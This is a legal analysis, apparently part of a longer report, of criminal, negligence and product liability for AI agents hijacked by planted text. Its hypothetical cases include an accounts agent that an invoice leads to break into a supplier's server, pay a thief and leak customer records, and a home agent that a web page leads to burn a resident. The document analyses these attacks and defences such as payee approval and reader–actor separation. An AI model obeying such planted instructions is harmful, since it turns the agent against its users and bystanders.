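Every company that sells or uses AI agents knows that attackers can sometimes hijack them with planted text. This general knowledge cannot be enough for a hacking conviction, or anyone who deployed an agent would be guilty whenever an attacker hijacked it. The same knowledge may matter a great deal in a negligence claim, which does not require intent.

The position changes once someone knows about a particular hijacking. Suppose the firm's security team discovers on Tuesday that the agent entered the supplier's server on Monday and is still following the planted text. A manager decides to keep the agent running because the month's bills are due, and it enters the server again on Wednesday. The firm did not intend Monday's access, but by Wednesday it knew that the agent would probably break in again if left running.

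Under the CFAA, the manager could argue that the aim was to pay bills. This argument has some force, because an intentional act under the statute is one that the person consciously wanted. However, the Supreme Court observed in *United States v. Bailey* (1980) that for most crimes it makes little difference whether a person wanted a result or knew it was practically certain. A jury could also infer intent from a decision to keep using the agent. That inference would be weaker if the firm had blocked the agent's route to the supplier and reasonably believed the block had worked.

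Section 502 is more dangerous for the manager because it requires only that the person "knowingly" access a computer or cause access to it. English law could lead to the same result. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if the defendant knew a result was virtually certain. If a court applied this to unauthorised access, the manager's aim of paying bills would be a weak defence.

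Switching off the alerts would not necessarily protect the firm. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, so a firm that merely neglected to monitor its agent would not meet the test.

The model vendor may be the first to learn of the intrusion, since some vendors scan the text that their models process. If a vendor's staff confirmed that a customer's agent was breaking into a server and kept supplying the model, the vendor could no longer say it was unaware. A prosecutor would still have to show that the vendor accessed the server or caused the access, and *Perplexity* makes that difficult when the vendor only returns text. A charge of aiding and abetting may also fail, because it generally requires intent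 to help the crime succeed. The vendor's position would be much weaker if its own servers ran the agent, because it could stop the intrusion directly and its computers would be the ones connecting to the supplier.

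## Negligence when a criminal triggers the harm

A company's general knowledge that attackers can hijack AI agents matters much more in a negligence claim than in a hacking case. In the invoice case, the customers whose records leaked could sue the firm that deployed the agent, and the firm could sue the integrator and the model vendor. Each claimant would have to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
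2. The defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care.
3. The breach caused the harm, and no intervening act broke the legal link between them.
4. The law allows compensation for that kind of loss.

Every defendant would blame the attacker. If a later crime always broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, only the attacker could be liable in negligence for a hijacked agent.

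### Whether the thief's crime frees the others

American negligence law varies by state, but many courts consult the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the judges, professors and practising lawyers of the American Law Institute. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. Section 34 limits liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". A crime therefore doesn't free a defendant from liability if the risk of that crime made the defendant's conduct careless.

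*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives an example in which the crime does free the defendant from liability. A badly made car stalls on a railway line, and a train driver who has plenty of time to stop runs it over out of malice. The carmaker is not liable for the death under section 34, because murderous train drivers are not among the risks that make it careless to sell a car that stalls.

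The invoice case is different. The main reason to restrict an agent that reads strangers' mail is that a stranger may plant instructions in the mail. Under the Restatement's test, the thief's crime is the very risk that the other parties should have guarded against.

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky argue that these sections of the Restatement present a recommended change as existing law. Courts, they say, have long treated enabling another person's wrong differently from causing harm directly. Under the Restatement's approach, they write, a fertiliser manufacturer that failed to guard against misuse could be liable to the victims of a terrorist's bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed such a claim in 1999. A model vendor could use the same argument, so the answer may depend on whether a state's courts follow the Restatement.

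English law starts from a rule more favourable to defendants. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. Lord Goff said that people generally have no duty to stop strangers from deliberately harming others. He allowed exceptions, for example where the defendant has taken on responsibility for protecting the claimant, or has created a source of danger that a stranger might foreseeably set off.

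*Stansbie v Troman* (1948) illustrates the first exception. A decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay because he should have locked the door to guard against thieves. An integrator that agrees to protect a firm's accounts agent from planted instructions is in much the same position. A model vendor that has never dealt with the firm is closer to the cinema owner.

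### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

American courts recently considered a similar problem in lawsuits over stolen cars. Between 2011 and 2021, Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without the right key. An immobiliser cost about $170. By 2015, 96% of other companies' cars had one, against 26% of Kias and Hyundais. Thieves could start the cars with a USB cord in under 90 seconds, and videos showing how set off a craze for stealing them among teenagers. These are the claimants' allegations, which the courts had to assume were true at this early stage.

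In the Sixth Circuit's *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025), teenagers driving stolen cars killed one person and badly injured another. Ohio's highest court had already ruled that owners who leave their keys in the car are not liable for a thief's careless driving, and the trial judge applied the same rule to the manufacturers. The appeals court reversed 2–1. It held that foreseeability depends on what someone in the defendant's position should know, and that a manufacturer must be an expert in its own product. Federal regulators had warned in a 1968 safety standard that 18.2% of stolen cars became involved in accidents. The manufacturers needed to foresee only the general risk, not the online craze.

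Judge Eric Murphy dissented on this point because he considered the thieves' negligent driving an intervening cause, according to Stites & Harbison's *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars*. The claimants had abandoned negligence on appeal, leaving their claims for defective design under Ohio's product liability statute. But the statute uses ordinary causation rules, so the reasoning is relevant to negligence too.

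Seventeen cities and towns also sued, over the cost of responding to the thefts. In the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the manufacturers argued that they had no duty to protect cities from criminals. The court allowed negligence claims to proceed under Wisconsin and Ohio law, because a duty to design a product with reasonable care is distinct from a duty to control thieves. The Ohio ruling may matter less in practice, because ten days earlier a federal judge in California had found that Ohio law prevents such claims by five of the state's cities, according to *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over*.

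New York law was less clear. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the state's highest court held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to the relatives of people killed with handguns, partly because there were so many possible claimants and their link to the manufacturers was remote. The Ninth Circuit thought the car cases might be different, since nobody in *Hamilton* had alleged that the guns were defective, and it asked the New York court to decide. Business groups urged that court to reject any duty based on foreseeability alone. The case settled in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), apparently before the court answered.

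Much of the litigation has ended in settlement. In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia agreed with a group of states to offer a free hardware fix that they think could cost over $500 million (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*). Kansas City's settlement is part of a wider national agreement (Brooks, 2026, *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention*). About 200 insurers are still suing. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived their claims against the Korean parent companies, but it decided only whether a California court can hear them (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). None of these rulings or settlements established that the manufacturers were negligent.

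A hijacked agent is an easier case for the claimant in one respect, because a thief who plants text in an invoice is trying to take the money directly, whereas the injuries in *Moshi* required a theft and then careless driving. But carelessness is harder to prove. The carmakers left out a cheap, effective device that nearly all their competitors fitted, and no integrator can buy an equivalent for an agent.

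### Duties of the deployer, the integrator and the vendor

Under the reasoning in *Moshi*, a small firm that buys an accounts agent resembles the car owner, while the integrator and the vendor resemble the manufacturer. But the firm has a closer connection to its customers than a car owner has to a passing pedestrian, because it collected their records. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania medical centre. The state's highest court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data and that the hackers' crime did not remove that duty. Some other states disagree, and a court might distinguish customers from employees, but the firm in the invoice case would struggle to argue that it owed its customers no duty.

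In England, the fullest guidance is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published in July 2026. It covers only unintentional harm caused by AI, so it applies to the firm, the integrator and the vendor but not the thief. The statement is not law, though English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

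The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's, and an AI is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. The firm could still be vicariously liable for an employee who carelessly gave the agent access to every customer record.

A few defendants also owe a non-delegable duty, which means they remain responsible for someone's protection even if they hand the work to others. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, for example, and hospitals owe their patients safe treatment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks such a defendant is likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI even if it used the AI carefully. A hospital whose hijacked agent altered a patient's dose could therefore be liable without being at fault. The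 firm in the invoice case probably owes its customers no such duty.

The duties become weaker higher up the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of a tool for reading medical scans. The tool's developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The company that trained the underlying model is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that it is hard to show the company should have foreseen a particular one.

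This reason for sparing the vendor is less convincing for indirect prompt injection. An agent that reads email and makes payments is a predictable use of a modern model, and vendors test for unintended payments. The vendor may not know that this firm exists, but it knows the kind of harm and roughly how attackers cause it. A vendor that sells its model specifically for use in agents should find it harder to use the model's generality as a defense.

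The taskforce also considers whether a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" by releasing an AI without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain harms. It says such liability is "not impossible" but likely to be rare, especially for developers of general-purpose systems, whom it compares to knife manufacturers who know that some buyers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The firm also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal allowed a claim over dangerous working practices in Bangladeshi shipbreaking yards to proceed against a company involved in selling a ship for scrap. Still, A&O Shearman expects successful claims to be very rare, because English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indefinite class of people.

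Another problem with the knife comparison is that a knife manufacturer's customer is the person who misuses the knife, whereas the thief in the invoice case turns the firm's own agent against the firm. The vendor is more like a locksmith whose locks sometimes open for strangers.

Two further parts of the statement could increase the responsibility of companies that build agents. The taskforce thinks a developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman sees a danger that this will discourage updates, but expects developers to be more worried about liability for leaving a known flaw unfixed. The more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. But the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle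 to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless the law develops.

### Reasonable care when no defence is complete

No known defence stops every attack, so a successful attack does not prove that anyone was careless. The claimant has to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant who did not take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the probability of harm, P is the size of the reduction.

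Suppose the integrator could have required a person to approve every new payee before the agent sends money. This would cost $4,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and reduce the yearly chance of the $300,000 loss from 4% to 0.4%, so the expected yearly loss would fall from $12,000 to $1,200. The table compares this with a more expensive measure that has the same effect.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented per year | Careless to omit it? |
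|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves new payees | $4,000 | $10,800 | Yes |
| A costlier measure with the same effect | $50,000 | $10,800 | No |

The first result assumes that the person who checks the payee also discovers the attack before the agent sends out the records or deletes anything. If the check stops only the $48,000 payment, it prevents an expected loss of 3.6% × $48,000, or $1,728 a year, which is less than the check costs. A claimant would then have a stronger argument that the agent should not have had access to all the customer records. An equally effective limit on that access would prevent $8,640 a year in expected losses, so omitting it would be careless if it cost less than that.

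The right value of L also depends on who is suing. The $300,000 is the firm's own loss, so it applies if the firm sues the integrator. If a customer sues the firm, the court should count harm to customers, such as identity theft, which the $300,000 leaves out.

Courts rarely do this calculation. Nobody knows the probability that a particular agent will face an effective attack, and success rates from competitions are a poor substitute. American juries usually make a general judgment, while English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. In the cities' case against Kia and Hyundai, the trial judge found that the harm from widespread theft outweighed the "relatively slight" burden of fitting reasonable anti-theft measures. In an earlier ruling on the insurers' claims, he wrote that "the level of fault is almost entirely on the defendants", according to Carrier Management (2023).

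The deployer's duty of reasonable care mostly concerns what the agent can access and who checks its work. The taskforce thinks professionals are likely to be negligent if they use AI without proper checks on the product or without human oversight of its output. An accounts firm that ignored the integrator's warnings would have a weak defence for the same reason.

The integrator will often control the cheapest precautions, such as requiring approval for new payees. A vendor can train the model to resist attacks, offer detectors and publish honest test results. Its competitors' results are also evidence of what is possible. On the benchmark that Anthropic reported in September 2026, most other companies' models were far easier to hijack than Fable 5.1. The vendor of one of those models would be in a position somewhat like Kia's in 2015, though a court would want evidence that the vendor could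 have used the better method at a reasonable cost.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand found the tugs unseaworthy without them because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for AI agents, which are new and have few settled practices.

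Omitting a precaution also becomes harder to justify as knowledge of a flaw spreads. In 2002, a visitor to clothing company Guess's website used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the site had been open to this well-known attack since at least October 2000, and that Guess could have prevented it with simple, low-cost measures. In the 2003 settlement, Guess agreed to set up a security programme and have independent experts assess it every two years.

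The Guess case was about deception, since the company had told customers that it kept their data encrypted, and it ended in a settlement, which does not bind other courts. But it shows that a regulator expected an ordinary retailer to fix a technical flaw that programmers had been discussing for a few years. Indirect prompt injection is now at least as well known as SQL injection was then. The comparison is weaker on the remedy, because only SQL injection has a complete fix. A court could expect a company to limit the agent's permissions and require approval for risky actions, but not to make the model immune.

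### Proving that the precaution would have worked

The claimant must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. If approval of new payees reduces the yearly chance of the loss from 4% to 0.4%, it prevents nine out of ten such losses, so a court could conclude that it would probably have prevented this one. By contrast, training that would have reduced the chance from 4% to 3% would have prevented only one loss in four. Even if the vendor was careless to omit that training, the attack would probably have succeeded anyway.

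The vendor may therefore escape liability even if a small improvement to its model would prevent many losses across its customers. General percentages are also only a starting point, because evidence about the actual attack may support a different conclusion. Lawyers could run the agent on the same invoice many times, with and without the safeguard, and compare the results. The taskforce mentions such simulations. They would be less reliable if the vendor had since replaced the model.

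The taskforce suggests that English courts could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information makes causation hard to prove. It also sees no reason in principle why the rule on "material contribution" could not apply to AI. Under this rule, if several careless parties each contribute to a single harm, a claimant may not have to prove that the harm would not have happened without a given party's breach. This could help the claimant if the vendor's weak model and the integrator's loose permissions both contributed to the leak.

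### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Even a claimant who proves all this may recover nothing for a purely financial loss, one that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) is the standard English example. Contractors cut a power cable, which halted work at a factory. The factory owner recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the profit on other metal the factory could have processed had the power stayed on. The rule prevents one careless act from creating liability to an unlimited number of people. American states have similar rules with different exceptions.

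| Loss | Likely position in negligence |
|---|---|
| $48,000 payment | Purely financial, so usually not recoverable without an exception |
| $240,000 response to the leak | Mostly purely financial |
| $12,000 to restore the ledgers | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
| The resident's burn | Recoverable |
| The erased photographs | Uncertain, and the market value is close to nothing |

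The main English exception applies where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as a professional adviser does. An integrator that designed this firm's payment system might qualify, but a vendor with no direct dealings with the firm probably would not. The firm has a contract with the integrator, and many American courts will not let a customer use negligence to recover financial losses that the contract could have dealt with. In *Dittman*, by contrast, the employees could claim purely financial losses because the employer's duty to protect their data did not come from a contract.

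The same carelessness can therefore lead to very different results. The burned resident in the household case has a conventional injury claim, but in the invoice case most of the $300,000 may be unrecoverable in negligence, even if the integrator was plainly careless.

### California's AB 316 and shared fault

California's Assembly Bill 316 created section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy for harm. LASST cites this rule in its suit against OpenAI. Without it, the integrator in the invoice case might argue that no person chose to send the $48,000 and the model produced the payment command by itself.

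AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so it does not by itself make the integrator liable. The integrator could blame the thief, or the firm for granting too much access.

The thief's act would have to be unusual to completely break the link between the negligence and the harm. Justia's *CACI No. 432*, a page on California's standard jury instruction about intervening conduct, quotes a court as saying that another person's negligent act does not break this link if a reasonable person would not find it "highly extraordinary". Foreseeability is also the main issue when the act is a crime. Planted instructions are a well-known way to attack agents, so this defence should usually fail.

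Shared fault is a more realistic way for the integrator to reduce what it pays. Suppose the firm's whole $300,000 loss is recoverable, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the thief, 20% to the integrator and 10% to the firm. If each defendant pays only its own share, the integrator owes $60,000 and the firm will probably never collect the thief's $210,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the integrator could owe $270,000, everything except the firm's own share. Some states also make a defendant who failed to guard against a particular crime pay the criminal's share. In England, each wrongdoer is generally liable to the victim for the whole loss and can then claim a contribution from the others.

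### When care cannot remove the risk

Negligence may be inadequate for a danger that no reasonable precaution can eliminate. Even with a person approving new payees, the firm still has a 0.4% chance each year of losing $300,000. If 10,000 similar firms take the same precaution, about 40 will lose a total of $12 million each year. Because nobody was careless, the victims recover nothing in negligence, while the companies that sell agents keep their profits.

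In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell identified a related weakness in negligence rules. A company that takes reasonable care does not pay for the remaining harm, so it has little reason to consider whether it is selling too much of a dangerous product. A vendor also has less reason to invest in new defences if a court would not yet consider it careless to lack them.

A company is arguably negligent for using an agent at all in some settings. David C advises that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which could support this argument. A court might decide, for example, that an agent that reads strangers' email should never control a bank account. But courts more readily find that a safeguard was missing than that a whole business activity is unreasonable, especially if the activity is common and useful.

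Defenders of negligence can also point out that the standard of care rises as defences improve. If the $50,000 measure later costs $5,000, a company with no equivalent safeguard would be careless to omit it. The rising standard helps future victims more than current ones.

The strongest objection to going beyond negligence is that it would make technology companies insurers against crime. Ohio's courts gave a similar reason for protecting owners of stolen cars. A firm that uses an accounts agent benefits from cheaper bookkeeping, can negotiate its contract and can buy insurance, so it may be fair to leave some of the remaining risk with it. That argument is much weaker for the customers whose records leaked or the resident who was burned, since they may not have known the agent existed. If everyone took reasonable care, a person injured by the agent would have to rely on strict liability,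 for example for a defective product.

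## Whether a manipulable agent is a defective product in the United States

The claimant in an American product liability case must show that the defendant sold a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury, but does not have to prove carelessness. The burned resident in the household case is the natural claimant. State law governs these claims, and courts do not yet seem to have applied it to an agent that followed planted text.

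### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability rules developed around physical goods. Many states follow section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an older summary of the law by the American Law Institute, whose examples of products include a car, a water heater and a chair. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but also includes things like electricity if people distribute and use them similarly enough to tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. For example, they have rejected claims that a violent video game was a defective product because it inspired a killing.

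The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to its characters and killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service, but Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused to dismiss the product liability claims. She ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than what the characters expressed. The app did not confirm users' ages, and the company had designed the characters to have human mannerisms.

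McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see the case as part of a switch in mindset "from service to product". But Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court reviewed the decision. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

No later ruling has settled the question. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to them, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge has coordinated twelve suits in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. OpenAI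 is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The distinction in *Garcia* should help someone injured by an agent. In the chatbot cases, the harm comes through a conversation, so the company can argue that the claim is about words. The home agent burns the resident by changing a heating setting, and nobody has to read or believe anything. The company could reply that words on a web page led to the change, but the resident is objecting to a design that lets the agent act on such words.

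Agents that run on the supplier's own servers for a monthly fee are harder to classify. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) considers the argument that an agent is a service particularly strong when the manufacturer operates the system and charges for the output, because the manufacturer may not have sold anything. He still expects courts to treat AI agents as products. This seems right for a home agent that a company supplies in the same form to thousands of households, but an accounts agent that an integrator builds for a single firm looks more like a professional service. The EU has avoided most of this dispute by expressly including software in its new Product Liability Directive.

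### The two design tests

A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes one unit differ from its intended design, such as a cracked valve. Every copy of a home agent has the same weakness to planted text, so the resident would normally claim a design defect. Courts use two tests for design defects, and some states use both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimants in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated ChatGPT suits, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Ordinary buyers of a home agent probably expect it to make mistakes, such as heating an empty house, but few would expect that a web page could make it burn someone.

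Consumers' expectations may fall as they learn about prompt injection, and the consumer expectations test would then protect them less, even though the danger had not changed. California's highest court also limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A manufacturer would argue that agents are too new and complicated for people to judge that way.

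The risk-utility test compares the product with a safer version. Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". Herbosch points out that this is close to negligence. The liability is strict mainly in name, because a manufacturer is not liable for a design that had no reasonable alternative.

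The burden of proof can matter as much as the test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help a resident who cannot see how the agent works. In many other states, the claimant has to produce the alternative design.

### A safer design for the household agent

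Several changes to the software around the model would have prevented at least part of the harm, so the resident does not need to design a model that resists every attack.

| Safer design | Effect in the household case | Manufacturer's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum temperature that the model cannot change | Prevents the burn | Weak, if the limit still allows normal heating |
| Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | The family gets its photographs back | Extra storage, and a delay for users who want data gone |
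| A resident must confirm dangerous or permanent actions | Prevents both harms if the resident refuses | People get tired of requests and approve them without reading |
| One part of the agent reads and another part acts | The web page cannot reach the heating or the photographs | The agent can do fewer tasks |

The last design needs some explanation. Suppose the consumer asks the agent to find the cheapest electricity tariff:

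1. The acting part sees only the consumer's request. It decides that the task requires a web search and no other tool.
2. The reading part opens the web pages. It has no tools, and can return only a company name and a price.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer has this form and discards everything else.
4. The acting part compares the prices and reports the cheapest.

This design would stop hidden text from turning up the heating, though the text could still falsify a price. The agent would also lose the ability to act on outside messages, such as a landlord's email with instructions for the boiler. The Third Restatement requires a *reasonable* alternative design, and Herbosch notes that one without the product's distinctive advantages may not qualify.

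A confirmation step preserves more of the agent's usefulness, and Herbosch counts better tools for human oversight among the possible alternative designs. He also warns of "alert fatigue", when people who often override warnings stop paying attention to them. The manufacturer should therefore save confirmations for rare and serious actions. Ordinary software rather than the model should write the confirmation request, because the planted text could make the agent describe a dangerous temperature as a routine update.

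These designs also avoid a difficulty that Herbosch identifies in claims over self-driving cars, where a victim may have to show that the developer should have tested for a particular kind of crash. A temperature limit works whatever the hidden text says, so the resident need not show that anyone could have predicted the text's wording.

The resident's best argument combines the temperature limit with a confirmation step for permanent deletions. Both are cheap and familiar from ordinary appliances and computers. A claim that relied only on separating the two parts of the agent would be riskier, because the experts would disagree about how much the separation would reduce the agent's usefulness.

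### The manufacturer's defence

The manufacturer would argue that every current model can be manipulated, and the results of the Gray Swan competition support this. As in negligence, this is a good defense against a claim that the model should have been immune, but a poor one against a claim that the manufacturer knew about the weakness and should have limited the temperatures the model could set. In California, AB 316 also bars the manufacturer from blaming the agent's autonomy.

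The manufacturer would also argue that it disclosed the risk. Under the commentary to section 402A, a product is not defective if it carries a warning that makes it safe when the user follows it. The Third Restatement's commentary is stricter, and requires a reasonable safer design where a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. A warning is especially weak protection here because the user cannot see the hidden text and can avoid it only by using the agent less.

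An inadequate warning can by itself make a product defective. A consumer who reads the notice "AI can make mistakes" would not learn that a stranger's web page could take control of the heating. A better warning would explain this risk and advise the consumer to disconnect the agent from the heating before letting it browse.

The claimant must show that a proper warning would have made a difference. In *Garcia*, the mother's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app was enough at the first stage. A claim can fail if the user never read the existing warnings or already knew the risk. Herbosch adds that the warning generally has to reach the person who uses or oversees the product, who may not be the person the product hurts. If the consumer ignored a clear warning, the burned resident could lose a warning claim without having seen the warning, but would still have the design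 claim.

### Hackable products that have not hurt anyone

In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), car owners sued, claiming that hackers could get into the computer components of their Toyota and General Motors cars. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because the owners had not alleged any actual harm from the risk, according to Lexis Legal News (2018).

The second case began in 2015, when *Wired* magazine described how researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee through its uConnect entertainment system while a *Wired* journalist was driving. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles (Brower, 2020) and provided a free software update. Federal regulators found that the update removed the flaw, and nobody successfully hacked any other vehicle, according to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022). Four owners sued on behalf of everyone who had bought or leased the affected models,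 arguing that they had overpaid.

The trial court at first let the *Flynn* owners continue because they might have a case if they could prove that the recall had left some flaws unfixed and that this reduced the cars' value, according to the Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Declines Connected Vehicle Lawsuit*. They never produced the proof. Proskauer's *Jeep Drivers' Claims Come to a Screeching Halt* notes that they lacked evidence such as falling resale prices or a danger so immediate that owners had to stop driving. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022.

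Both cases failed on standing, the rule that a person who sues in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Neither court decided that a hackable car is free of defects. The burned resident clearly has standing without having to argue about resale prices.

The resident must still prove a defect. *Moshi*, the stolen-car case against Kia and Hyundai, is more useful here than *Cahen* or *Flynn*, because people had been hurt and the court let their design claims proceed. It supports the view that a product can be defective because it is too easy for a criminal to misuse.

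Families whose agents have never been hijacked are in much the same position as the Jeep owners. Their one advantage is that no manufacturer can point to an update that removes the weakness, but they would still need evidence that the weakness makes the agent worth less than they paid.

### Dividing responsibility between vendor and integrator

The integrator that sells the finished agent is responsible for defects in all of it, including the model. The model vendor is a component supplier, and the Third Restatement makes component suppliers liable in two situations:

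- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

*Garcia* applied this rule to AI. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied computing services that the app needed to run. Conway said that Google would not be a component supplier if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, but let the claim continue because the alleged involvement went much further. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

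To use the first route in the household case, the resident would have to show that the model itself was defective. A weakness that every model shares is unlikely to be enough. The claim would be stronger if the model were far easier to hijack than its competitors, and Anthropic's published benchmark results show very large differences between models. The vendor would answer that the same model is safe in a program that only drafts letters, and that the integrator made it dangerous by connecting it to a boiler.

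The second route depends on what the vendor did for this particular agent. A vendor that sells the same access to thousands of customers has probably not participated in the integration, and under the Third Restatement's commentary, technical advice alone is not enough. A vendor whose engineers helped decide that the agent could change the heating without confirmation would have a much weaker defense.

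The integrator is therefore usually the better defendant, because it chose the tools and could have added the temperature limit. The division makes little difference to the victim if one company does both jobs. The victim is worse off if the consumer connected a general-purpose agent to the heating with homemade software, because there may be no commercial integrator to sue. The consumer would normally be liable only for negligence, since they are not in the business of selling agents.

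### How far existing law needs to change

Herbosch argues that AI agents resemble traditional products closely enough for existing tort law to handle them with some adjustments. He favours strict liability for the developers of highly complex systems, such as self-driving cars, and a more flexible standard for deployers that becomes stricter the more they know about the agent. He also worries that developers who pay for all the harm, but receive only part of the benefit to society, will invest too little. He proposes spreading some of the cost through insurance or public subsidies.

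The article expressly leaves out vulnerabilities to hacking, so its conclusions may not all apply to manipulated agents. When an agent misreads a medical scan, the company can compare its error rate with a doctor's. A hijacked agent fails because someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker who finds text that works can reuse it repeatedly, so a low average error rate is less reassuring.

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues that the Third Restatement's malfunction rule can make AI developers strictly liable however careful their design. His July 2026 article, which The ALI Adviser summarises, starts from the rule that a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag has specific physical triggers, so it can work as intended and still fail to save a passenger. But AI developers tend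 to set goals such as "do not crash", so every crash counts as a malfunction. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

If a company designs its agent to ignore instructions planted in web pages, the agent departs from its intended design whenever such an attack succeeds. A competitor that never attempted this safeguard might escape this kind of liability, because its agent was never intended to resist the attack.

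Geistfeld would return to what he considers the original meaning of section 402A, which defines a defect as a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so an injury alone would not prove a malfunction.

Under Geistfeld's approach, unlike the risk-utility test, the resident could win without presenting a better design, by showing that the agent did something no reasonably informed consumer would expect. However, this approach gives more weight to warnings, so a frank notice about hijacking could lower expectations enough to defeat the claim, even if the manufacturer had left out a cheap temperature limit. For planted text, the risk-utility test seems the better main test because it focuses on precautions that the manufacturer, not the user, controls.

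### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

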